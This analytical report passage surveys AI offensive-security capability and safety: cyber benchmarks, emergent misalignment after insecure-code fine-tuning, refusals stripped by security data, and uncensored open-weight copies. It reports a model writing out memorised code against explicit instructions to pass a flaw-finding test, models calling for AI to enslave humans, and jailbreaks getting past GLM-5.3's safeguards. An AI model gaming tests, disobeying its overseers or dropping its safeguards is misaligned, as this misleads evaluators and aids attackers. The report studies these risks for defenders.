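A model that scores well on one kind of CTF may score poorly on another. The same Qwen agent solved 55% of the high-school tasks, 3% of the university tasks and 6.5% of the professional ones. Models that could solve some professional challenges completed none of the imitation networks in OpenAI's ranges, although Wallace and colleagues thought a security professional could complete them all. They add that real company networks are even more complex.

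Part of the reason is that errors compound over a long attack. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, the model gets each one right 90% of the time, and any mistake ends the attempt. The model will finish about 3% of the time (0.9^32 ≈ 0.034). At 98% per step, it will finish about 52% of the time. Real attackers can recover from some mistakes, so these numbers are only illustrative. But they suggest how a model could do well on short exercises and still fail every range, and how a modest improvement in reliability could make a large difference. Pass@12 is a poor measure of that kind of improvement.

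Retrying is also far less useful on a live network, which an attacker cannot reset. The largest gains Wei and colleagues measured came from repeated attempts, so those gains apply to targets an attacker can copy, such as a program on their own computer. If a target allows only one attempt, the attacker has to prepare beforehand. Of the two preparations in the study, self-training lowered the score by 2 points and a redesigned workflow raised it by 8.

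Wallace and colleagues estimated how far retrying alone could take gpt-oss. They fitted its results to the formula

pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, k is the number of attempts and α allows for attempts that tend to fail in the same way. If α is 1, every attempt counts in full. If α is 0.5, a hundred attempts are worth only ten independent ones. They estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. A well-funded attacker could afford that when searching open-source code for flaws, but 367 attempts against a live system would probably attract attention.

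A poor CTF score is more informative than a good one. A model that cannot solve isolated puzzles, with the right tools installed and nobody defending, probably cannot run an intrusion by itself, but one that can solve them may still lack the judgement and patience an intrusion requires. However, a poor score only measures the model working alone, and a skilled criminal could use the model for one difficult step and do the rest by hand. The score is also a minimum, because better scaffolding or more attempts might raise it. Wei and colleagues recommend that testers keep increasing the number of attempts and rounds until the score stops rising. If OpenAI's own estimate of the score at 367 attempts is right, its 12 attempts did not reach that point.

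### Newer models

Both experiments measured models from 2025 or earlier, and scores on cyber ranges have since risen from zero. *Nobody Trained GPT-5.5 to Hack. It Beat Human Cyber Experts Anyway*, a post on the personal blog monkfrom.earth, describes tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute in 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71% of the institute's expert tasks and completed a 32-step range. Another model, Mythos Preview, had completed the range three weeks earlier. The institute and OpenAI used different ranges, so the results are not directly comparable, but a 32-step attack is clearly far beyond what o3 and gpt-oss could do in August 2025.

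The institute attributes the improvement to better general reasoning, with security skill as a by-product. That fits what Wallace and colleagues saw when gpt-oss failed, since a model that manages its time and tools better would avoid many of the same mistakes. The blog's title claims more than a test score can show. Ruling out a contribution from security training would require comparing GPT-5.5 with a version trained without any security tasks.

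Better general models could make specialised training less useful, because they may already know whatever a public dataset would teach them. They could also make it more useful, because a newer model can sometimes succeed at tasks that gave its predecessors no reward, which gives reinforcement learning more successes to learn from. *Mastermind* and *MiMo-V2.6* already train on flaws in real software, which OpenAI's 264 challenges did not include.

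The most useful follow-up study would fine-tune a current open-weight model on real flaws and then count how often it completes an unfamiliar range on its first attempt, because a live attack requires that reliability. Wallace and colleagues did not expect their reassuring result to last. They wrote that even small open-weight models might reach OpenAI's "High" level if progress continued at a similar pace.

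## What training on security data does to a model's refusals

Further training can also remove a model's refusals by accident, even when a company only wants a better security assistant. The attacker OpenAI imagined in its worst-case study, by contrast, wanted gpt-oss to stop refusing.

A model's refusals depend on the same weights as its other behaviour, and imitation training includes no check on whether older behaviour survives. Training on thousands of requests about phishing paired with full answers makes the model more likely to answer the next such request, and possibly requests on other subjects too. By 2024 researchers had shown that a very small number of harmful examples could undo a model's refusals. Security data is a harder case because the trainer has good reasons to include material about attacks. For example, a model can hardly learn to recognise phishing without descriptions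 of it.

### CyberLLMInstruct

*CyberLLMInstruct* (ElZemity, Arief and Li, 2025), from the University of Kent, studies how training on security data affects a model's refusals. Its dataset contains 54,928 instruction-response pairs. The researchers call the material pseudo-malicious because the responses describe attacks step by step, sometimes in pseudo-code, but contain no working harmful code. Malware accounts for 35% of the dataset, and phishing and other social engineering for 25%. The rest includes password attacks, denial-of-service attacks and zero-days. The researchers published both the dataset and the pipeline that produced it.

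The researchers fine-tuned seven open-weight models on the data and tested them using the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, a security organisation's list of the main weaknesses in software built on language models. One of these is prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions into text the model reads so that it follows them instead of its owner's. The prompt injection resistance score of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, fell from 0.95 to 0.15, where 1 is best. Yet the fine-tuned models scored up to 92.50% on CyberMetric, a multiple-choice test of security knowledge.

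Neither figure measures hacking ability. CyberMetric tests recall, and the prompt-injection score measures how easily somebody can manipulate the model. The model's owner is the most exposed to such manipulation. If a company uses the model to summarise suspicious emails, for example, anyone who can email the company can try to give the model orders, and will succeed more often than before. A criminal running a private copy may get fewer refusals, but weaker resistance to manipulation does not make the model any better at finding or exploiting security flaws.

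### The same material with warnings added

The three researchers tested a possible remedy in a follow-up, *Analysing Safety Risks in LLMs Fine-Tuned with Pseudo-Malicious Cyber Security Data* (2025). They reworded every pair in the dataset to add warnings about misuse, statements about legal limits and responsible disclosure, and an explanation of how defenders use the information. They meant to keep the technical content the same.

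The researchers chose DeepSeek-R1 to reword the material. It had weaker safeguards, and they could run it on their own machines. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Llama 3 70B either refused to process the material or were impractical to run at that scale.

They then trained four models, including three from the original study, on each version of the data and tested them with garak, a security-testing tool from NVIDIA. It ran 14,395 tests covering seven of the ten OWASP categories. The table gives the results for Mistral 7B, and the other three models followed much the same pattern.

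| Category | Failures before training | After the original data | After the reworded data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 9.1% | 68.7% | 6.3% |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 16.7% | 58.9% | 12.6% |
| Data and model poisoning | 12.4% | 71.8% | 11.9% |
| Improper output handling | 8.9% | 50.1% | 5.4% |
| Excessive agency | 14.2% | 63.6% | 10.5% |
| Embedding weaknesses | 21.1% | 64.5% | 7.3% |
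| Misinformation | 16.0% | 74.6% | 20.8% |

The prompt-injection tests include attempts to persuade a model to break its rules as well as hidden instructions, so they partly measure refusals. The "data and model poisoning" category covers biased, toxic or illegal content, so a failure there does not mean that anyone tampered with the training data. The excessive-agency rates come from only 60 tests.

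Training on the original data raised failure rates by 40 to 64 percentage points for every model in every category. After training on the reworded data, all four models failed less often than before training in six categories. The exception was misinformation, where failure rates rose by 1.4 to 5.2 points.

The damage to the models' safeguards seems to come mostly from examples in which an assistant explains an attack with no sign of caution. Both versions of the dataset covered the same attacks, and the researchers trained the same models on them. If heavy fine-tuning on security topics were enough to destroy a model's safeguards, the reworded data should have done it too.

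It is less clear whether the reworded data still taught the models much about security. ElZemity and colleagues write that it preserved technical usefulness, but they report no test of the resulting models' security skills. Their timings give some reason to doubt it. Testing Mistral 7B took 69 minutes before training and 112 minutes after training on the original data. They attribute the increase to the model giving fuller answers instead of quick rejections. After training on the reworded data, testing took 65 minutes. By the same reasoning, that model may have been refusing or cutting its answers short about as often as it did before training, and a security analyst might find it little more helpful.

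The researchers describe the follow-up as independent validation, but it came from the same team and used the same dataset. It does show that the original drop was not specific to one testing tool.

### Insecure code and behaviour outside coding

Fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves when nobody asks for anything harmful. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. The requests did not mention security, and each answer was code with a security flaw and no comment or warning. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests.

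The fine-tuned GPT-4o also misbehaved in ordinary conversation. It said that AI should enslave humans, gave illegal or dangerous advice and praised Nazi ideology, although the training examples contained nothing of the kind. It gave such answers to eight open-ended questions 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. After the same training, the newer GPT-4.1 did so about half the time. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

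The 20% figure is probably higher than the general rate, because the researchers chose the eight questions for the interesting behaviour they produced. On 48 questions they fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. Another language model graded the answers.

Three control experiments narrowed down the cause. The effect did not appear after training on secure code, training to accept harmful requests, or training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for flawed code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the assistant's apparent intent matters. Quietly giving flawed code to a trusting user is deceptive, and the model may learn to be a deceptive assistant in general.

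This failure differs from the one in CyberLLMInstruct. The model trained on insecure code still refused most explicitly harmful requests, while the model trained to accept such requests did not misbehave more widely. A developer who tests only refusals could therefore approve a model that gives dangerous advice in response to innocent questions.

Most offensive security data resembles the teaching control more than the insecure code, because the user asks for an exploit and the assistant supplies it without deceiving anyone. That should make emergent misalignment less likely, as the original control experiment suggested.

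### Misbehaviour that ordinary tests miss

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) weakened that reassurance by retesting the teaching control with GPT-4.1. Ordinary questions still produced almost no misbehaviour, but the rate rose to 7.1% when the questions were worded to resemble the training requests, while a model trained on secure code stayed near zero. The rate for GPT-4o was only 0.3%, so the effect may depend heavily on the model.

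The same happened when the researchers diluted the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. An earlier study had found that insecure code had to make up at least 75% of the examples before a model misbehaved. With GPT-4o, Dubiński and colleagues found misbehaviour below 0.4% on ordinary questions even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But when they asked for answers in a code-like format, misbehaviour reached 22.3% with 20% insecure code. Some misbehaviour appeared with as little as 5% insecure code.

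Training on good examples afterwards worked better. After 10,000 such examples, GPT-4o misbehaved in 0.41% of its answers in the code-like format, which was still about ten times the rate on ordinary questions.

The researchers also tried giving the model a fixed instruction during training that made the bad behaviour seem expected, so that it would not become part of the model's normal character. This mostly worked, but the behaviour returned when a later instruction resembled the one used in training, and sometimes even when the later instruction meant the opposite. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites another test of the method on a different kind of behaviour, in which two of six models became more willing to comply with explicit requests for what the training was supposed to prevent.

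A problem that appears only in code-like conversations might be rare in a general chatbot. Most of a security assistant's conversations are code-like, so the misbehaviour could appear in normal use even if the model passed a standard safety test.

### How common the effect is

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, ran a much larger replication on GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models. They trained each model separately on secure and insecure code and counted only the difference between the two, because any fine-tuning can disturb a model's behaviour a little. Instead of answering the eight questions, the models completed 240 unfinished sentences.

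GPT-4o misbehaved again, but of the 12 open-weight models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B did so in both training runs. Both were among the largest, with more than 200 billion parameters each. Three other models misbehaved in one run. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) cites a finding that, among Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, training on insecure code had this effect only on versions specialised for programming. However, Schreiber and Goldstein saw it in one run of a general-purpose Llama 3.1 model.

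Security researchers often fine-tune models with between 7 and 32 billion parameters, so the insecure-code result would be a small worry for most of them. But their models' size gives less protection with other data. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 did worse on the same test. They suggest that advice about patients' safety is closer in meaning to the test's questions about harm than code is. Data about attacking people's computers may also be closer to those questions than ordinary flawed code is, but Schreiber and Goldstein did not test any such data.

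They also found that models usually learned to write insecure code before they began to misbehave elsewhere. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided any statistically significant misbehaviour while keeping at least 90% of the new skill. Stopping early never achieved this with the medical data. Betley and colleagues had been more pessimistic about early stopping because skill and misbehaviour kept rising together in the Qwen coding model they tracked.

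The disagreement may be due to the choice of model, but "no significant difference" is also a weak guarantee with two runs per model. When Schreiber and Goldstein used prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B did about as badly as the fully trained one, while the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did no worse than its counterpart trained on secure code. Stopping early may have prevented the problem in DeepSeek-V3.1 but only hidden it in Qwen3-235B.

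### What a publisher can fix

A dataset's publisher can state a legitimate purpose in the requests, put warnings in the answers and label flawed code as flawed. The Kent results suggest that these measures protect people who use the data as published, though perhaps with some loss of usefulness. The publisher can also supply safety tests in the same format as the training examples, since the standard questions may miss a problem that the format brings out.

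Reinforcement learning exercises give publishers less to edit. A CTF may have no written answer where a publisher could add a warning, and the reward depends only on success, however recklessly the model acts. But publishers can make the check for success hard to cheat. Betley and colleagues cite work in which training on examples of reward hacking, meaning the use of loopholes to score well without doing the task, also led to wider misbehaviour. A check like the one Saebo and colleagues built, which compares a flawed program with a repaired copy, therefore has a safety benefit as well as giving more accurate scores.

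The trainer decides the rest, including which model to use, what other data to mix in and when to stop. Even a trainer without access to intermediate versions of the model has some control. Schreiber and Goldstein removed about three-quarters of GPT-4o's misbehaviour by making each training step change the model much less, and the model kept nearly all of its new skill. A publisher can recommend such precautions but cannot check whether anyone takes them.

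Careful wording also can't stop someone who wants a model that never refuses. That person can delete the warnings and keep the technical content, or use another dataset. The original CyberLLMInstruct, which made models trained on it less safe, is public, while ElZemity and colleagues describe the reworded version as in-house.

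## Open-weight models trained for security work and their modified copies

Someone who wants a model that is good at hacking may not need to train one, because developers have begun training such models and publishing the weights. The best-documented case is GLM-5.3, which the Beijing company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) trained to find software flaws and announced on 14 August 2026. By early October, other people were sharing copies with the refusals removed.

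### How Z.ai trained and released GLM-5.3

Z.ai made GLM-5.3 entirely by fine-tuning its previous model, GLM-5.2. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the method included reinforcement learning in simulated workspaces where the model attempts tasks. Z.ai needed more workspaces than its staff could build, so AI agents built some, along with some of the automatic checks. Another agent graded the attempts. Z.ai counted this grader's verdict only if the grader accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one, much as Saebo and colleagues' check compares a flawed program with a repaired copy.

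Some of the tasks were security exercises in controlled environments, which Z.ai added to make the model better at finding flaws. It also became much better at exploiting them. On ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing, Z.ai measured scores of 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 54.4% for GLM-5.3. According to the DeepLearning.AI article, this increase was larger than Z.ai intended.

OpenAI got almost no improvement from training gpt-oss on 264 CTFs, in striking contrast to Z.ai's gain. Z.ai used a larger and more varied set of tasks and also trained its model on long software engineering jobs at the same time. Because Z.ai has not disclosed the training data, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the gain came from the security exercises and how much from the model becoming a better programmer.

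Z.ai gave selected security partners access to the model first and delayed the public release of the weights by about two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. KrASIA describes this as a trusted access programme that limited the most sensitive security functions to partners and verified users. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers and presented the release as a gain for defenders. But the company acknowledged that once the weights were public, it could not control how people modified or used the model.

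Z.ai's evidence for the defensive benefit is a list of 2,436 flaws that its models found in 269 projects, including the Linux kernel. Press accounts differ on their severity. Axios reports that more than 1,000 are critical or high severity, while SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) describes 1,097 as medium to high. SC Media's count could therefore include many flaws that attackers would ignore.

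### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Z.ai's most quoted result is 84.5% on CyberGym, the benchmark of memory errors in open-source software. CyberGym requires only a proof of concept. In the same tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 83.8% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.6%, so the three models are effectively tied.

ExploitBench separates the models better. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built it from 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets a flawed copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. The score counts 16 milestones, from reaching the faulty code to arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can make the program run anything. Z.ai's own figures put GLM-5.3 more than 20 points behind both Mythos 5 (78.0%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (76.5%).

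Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, and Japan's AI Safety Institute, have run the same benchmark on GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. CAISI's score for GLM-5.2 comes from its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI's score for GLM-5.3 and the Japanese institute's results come from a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The table converts scores out of 16 into percentages.

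| Tester | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | 21.0% | 52.1% |
| CAISI | 21.4% | about 61% (best of three attempts) |

The agreement is good evidence that Z.ai did not inflate its score. In the Japanese institute's first run, however, GLM-5.3 scored only 0.61 out of 16, well below GLM-5.2's 2.80. The testers checked the records and found that the model had submitted nothing to the grading tool on 32 of the 41 tasks. They changed three settings that control how the test software handles the model's reasoning, and the score rose to 8.34. Attackers can change settings too, and the institute warns against treating a low score as proof that a model lacks a skill.

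After the correction, GLM-5.3 reached the top tier of exploits on eight tasks and achieved arbitrary code execution on seven of them. Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model from Anthropic, reached that tier on one task, and GLM-5.2 on none. The institute estimated that the whole test cost $679 in usage fees, or about $17 per flaw.

These exploits worked against V8 running by itself. A real browser runs V8 in a sandbox, which limits what compromised code can reach, so an attacker would also have to escape the sandbox. The flaws were also public, so GLM-5.3's training data may have included analyses of them or working exploits.

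### Anthropic's comparison with its own model

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected defenders because the model was skilled at writing exploits. In September the company compared the open-weight model GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 had similar abilities and lacked meaningful safeguards.

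*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. A second test required the model to take control of open-source programs drawn from OSS-Fuzz. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of 100 tasks, Mythos Preview on 6%, and GLM-5.2 on none. An Anthropic researcher also left GLM-5.3 working on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of human attention. It found several unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer, so at least some of its skill goes beyond exploiting flaws it could have read about.

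Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells access to closed models, so a finding that open release is dangerous supports both its business and its decision to restrict Mythos Preview. OpenAI has a similar interest. Its president, Greg Brockman, warned three days after the launch that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape."

The exploit counts are reasonably credible despite that interest. The Japanese test recorded seven successes on 41 tasks, or 17%, against Anthropic's 12%, a difference of about two tasks. The choice of comparison matters more, because Mythos Preview was already five months old and Anthropic had a stronger model by then. Near-parity with Mythos Preview therefore does not mean GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models.

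### Whole attacks and remembered code

Irregular, which had earlier tested o3, gave GLM-5.3 a harder kind of task. Its 13 scenarios are based on real incidents and require a model to choose a route through a simulated network, carry out steps that depend on one another and recover from failures. Irregular's earlier evaluation, *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, found that the previous model did best on short, self-contained tasks. GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 scenarios at least once each, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test.

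"At least once" is a generous standard for scenarios that imitate live networks. Still, all models had scored zero on OpenAI's ranges a year earlier, and here an open-weight model moved between machines, operated remote desktops and repaired its own scripts.

Another test by Irregular gives a reason to be careful with scores on flaw-finding. Its researchers planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code memorized from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs the researchers examined. A model that has memorized the original program can spot the planted change by comparing the two versions. GLM-5.3 repeatedly wrote out memorized code even when the researchers explicitly forbade it.

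Memory of this kind might raise scores on any benchmark built from public software, including CyberGym. It would help a real attacker less against a company's private code. But much of the world runs on open-source software, and a model's familiarity with the Linux kernel could help an attacker even if a tester would call it cheating.

### What the safeguards stopped

Z.ai had held back the weights partly to strengthen the model's safeguards, but tests after release suggest the delay achieved little. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks. Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. The comparison with Claude calls for some caution because Anthropic chose the techniques and was testing its own product alongside a rival's, but Irregular's result also suggests that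 GLM-5.3's safeguards are weak.

CAISI wrote 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when the testers added wording designed to defeat refusals. But it worked through ten ExploitBench tasks without refusing once. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI, a non-profit, also saw no refusals on its offensive security tasks.

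The model's refusals apparently depended more on stated bad intent than on the work requested. This makes some sense for a dual-use skill, but it means that the refusals mainly stop people who state a criminal purpose. CAISI also tested only what careful wording could achieve, without removing the refusals.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models by finding which earlier closed model an open-weight one matches and counting the months between their releases. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the institute gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, so the gap was four months.

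The institute also ran the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, a gap of just under seven months. The overall estimate of the gap was therefore four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The testers made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

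Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that open models lagged by six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October. CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind leading US systems, which roughly fits Anthropic's comparison with a model from April. These estimates use different tests and models, and are too imprecise to show whether the gap shrank or grew over the autumn. Epoch AI had earlier found an average gap of four months in general capability, so open models may lag somewhat further in security than in general capability.

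Measuring the gap in months can also give a misleading picture of the danger. If closed models improve slowly, a model four months behind is nearly as good as the best. If closed models have just improved sharply, as they did in April 2026 with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, a model with the same lag may be far weaker for a while and then catch up suddenly. This happened over the summer. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* tested an open-weight model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 ExploitBench flaws, while the best closed models averaged 20. The DeepLearning.AI article presented this as a sign that alarm about open models might exceed the threat. About a month later, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which managed seven in the Japanese institute's test.

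One run on the imitation network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far, but somebody attacking many weakly defended targets might still prefer it. Large open models are hard to run privately. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, so at one byte each its weights fill about 750 gigabytes. A criminal who wants privacy has to buy, rent or hijack servers, and the Japanese institute cites a report of attackers running an open-weight model in a cloud account they had taken over.

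### What defenders can do with the interval

UK AISI calls the gap preparation time because defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos Preview for this purpose, and Fasano and colleagues report that its partners found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software.

The benefit is uneven because a software company in such a programme can scan its own code months before GLM-5.3 exists, while a hospital outside it can only install the resulting patches, improve its backups and access controls, and replace systems that no longer get updates. Patches only help once they are installed, so four months may be plenty for a browser that updates itself but far too little for medical equipment. Z.ai's two-week delay gave its partners a little more time, enough to fix some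 of the flaws they found but probably not to get the fixes onto most users' machines.

Preparation also can't remove flaws nobody has found, and repairing a known flaw can help attackers. Open-source developers often publish the code for a fix before users receive the update. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes in the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The exploits needed a single click from the victim. The time attackers have to use such exploits depends on the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it, regardless of how many months open models trail closed ones. Developers can shorten this delay by shipping security updates sooner. They could also keep a fix private until the update is ready, but outside contributors would then find it harder to review.

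The Japanese institute suggests that organisations with too few staff to apply every patch promptly use model tests to help decide which patches to apply first. Security teams already rank flaws by technical severity, known exploitation and estimated likelihood of attack. If a new open-weight model can exploit a flaw that earlier models could not, a team could check whether it runs the affected version, whether outsiders can reach it, and whether the patch is in place. The institute has not tested whether this leads to better decisions, and a benchmark of 41 V8 flaws covers only a tiny part of the software most organisations run.

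### Thousands of copies on one platform

Attackers and defenders who want fewer refusals can download copies of open-weight models that others have already modified. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, published in the AI newsletter Transformer on 11 November, that Hugging Face had hosted more than 6,500 models in July with labels indicating that their safeguards had been removed.

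That number is a poor measure of the danger. The labels refer to refusals on any subject, from sex to chemistry, and removing refusals doesn't make a weak model more capable. The copies that matter most for security are the few based on capable models such as GLM-5.3, particularly if someone has also trained them on attack data.

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In early October the platform took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had explicitly marketed for offensive use. Another version from the same uploader, with its refusals removed, remained available to users who accepted some conditions. Other people's copies also stayed up, including some advertised for attacks. The makers of one claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer when Stokel-Walker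 asked why it had removed one model and left the others.

### Unrestricted, or designed for attack

The policy depends on what a model is designed for, which cannot be determined from its weights. Two people could each remove the refusals from GLM-5.3 and produce models that behave identically. If one described the result as a research model and the other as a hacking model, only the second would clearly violate the policy.

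A platform can enforce the rule by reading descriptions, which takes little effort and catches the most blatant cases. Enforcement also makes the models harder to find for beginners who search by purpose. But an uploader can get around the rule by writing a vaguer description, which leaves honest users knowing less about what they are downloading.

The way someone made the copy gives more evidence of its purpose. Removing refusals affects which requests a model will answer, while training on exploits can affect what it is able to do, so a copy with both changes looks more like an attack tool. But a company building an assistant for authorised testers might make the same two changes. Z.ai itself trained GLM-5.3 on security tasks.

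Testing models' behaviour has the same problem. If Hugging Face banned every model that attempts offensive tasks without refusing, it would have to ban the official GLM-5.3, which refused none of Irregular's tasks. A ban on models that comply with openly malicious requests would be narrower, and CAISI's results suggest that it might allow GLM-5.2 but exclude copies that do not refuse. However, Hugging Face would have to run thousands of tests and keep the questions secret so that uploaders could not train their models to pass.

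The marginal risk of a modified copy depends on how well the original resisted misuse. A modified copy of GLM-5.3 adds fairly little for a skilled attacker, who can bypass the original's safeguards with simple techniques or remove them for about $1,200, according to Vonk. A free download saves that money and, more importantly, means the attacker doesn't need to know how to remove the safeguards. In Stokel-Walker's article, Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could strip the safeguards themselves, but he regards offering the result to everyone as a different matter and wants a conversation with Hugging Face about it. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, called the modified models "certainly problematic."

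The developer of one tool for removing refusals replies that the process only makes a model answer what people ask. He maintains that most of the demand comes from legitimate research, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the dispute. Nobody has shown whether he is right. Woodward agrees that unrestricted models help professionals investigate flaws. People often cite Hugging Face's response to its July break-in as an example of this need, but Axios reports that the company used GLM-5.2, apparently as Z.ai had released it. The episode therefore supports open weights and less restrictive safeguards more than it supports removing every refusal.

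Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits of models without safeguards do not outweigh the risks, partly because whoever releases one loses control of it. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how refusals work inside a model, told Stokel-Walker that he felt torn. He would like researchers to look for a way to let users adapt a model to their needs without removing nearly all its limits. A tester might then have a model that writes exploits but still refuses to build ransomware. This would mostly help people who never wanted to remove every limit, by giving them an alternative to models without safeguards.

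## What published material adds to what attackers can already do

The most direct evidence of what publication adds for attackers is an experiment in which Saebo and colleagues had two models write exploits with and without a proof of concept.

### What each level leaves to do

The three experts who graded the proofs of concept in CyberDualEval assumed that each one did the minimum needed to demonstrate its flaw. If they could not decide how much work remained, they asked what kind of person could finish it.

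| Level | What the proof of concept provides | Who could turn it into an attack | Tasks (of 430) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A crash or other sign that the flaw is reachable | An expert exploit developer | 99 |
| 2 | A limited effect that the attacker controls | A seasoned vulnerability researcher | 58 |
| 3 | A general, reusable capability | An experienced offensive security engineer | 80 |
| 4 | The unauthorised result, or something trivially close | A competent engineer, or even a basic operator | 193 |

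A flaw that could eventually let someone take over a computer is still at level 1 if its demonstration only crashes a program, because the scale does not measure how serious a flaw is.

Almost two-thirds of the tasks are at level 3 or 4. The share is probably lower among everything researchers publish, because about 80% of the tasks come from Exploit-DB, where the researchers chose flaws with verified exploits, and Vulhub, which packages vulnerable applications for people to run.

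### How much the models gained

The experiment used 76 tasks. The two models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro, always received the vulnerable program's source code and a description of the flaw. They could use up to five million tokens per task.

DeepSeek gained most at level 4, where a proof of concept raised its success rate from 56% to 96%. This is unsurprising because little work remains at that level, so level 3 is a better test. DeepSeek succeeded on three more of the 24 tasks there, which could easily be chance, but MiMo's gain of seven is more convincing.

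The proofs of concept do not seem to have helped the models at level 1. Neither model built an exploit for any of the nine level 1 tasks that the researchers added for this experiment. However, the researchers knew of no exploit for those nine, so some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit.

Across levels 3 and 4, the models succeeded in 61 of 102 attempts even without a proof of concept, compared with 87 of 102 with one. So they would probably have written about 70% of those 87 exploits using only the source code and the description, and withholding the proof of concept would have prevented the other 30%. Withholding it would also have made many of the remaining exploits more expensive, because both models used far fewer tokens when they had a level 3 or 4 proof of concept.

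That 70% may be too high for newly discovered flaws, because the flaws in the experiment were public and the models' training data may have included exploits for them. The automatic check uses a random secret, so a model can't pass by reciting a memorised answer, but it could still pass by reusing a memorised exploit.

These results suggest that a researcher can publish a demonstration that causes only a harmless crash without helping attackers much, even attackers who use AI. A level 3 or 4 demonstration deserves more caution, especially before users have installed the fix. But a detailed description of the flaw may help an attacker with AI more than the demonstration does.

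These results depend on grades that the experts found hard to assign. Their agreement was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.615, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They could also ask to see a language model's suggested grade before giving their own, which may have raised their agreement. The experiment tested models working alone, so a human exploit developer might gain more or less from the same material.

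### Which requests the models refused

Saebo and colleagues also tested whether ten models helped with safe requests and refused risky ones. They counted explaining a flaw or writing a level 1 or 2 proof of concept as safe, and writing an exploit or a level 3 or 4 proof of concept as risky. Each model received 587 safe requests and 703 risky ones, once each.

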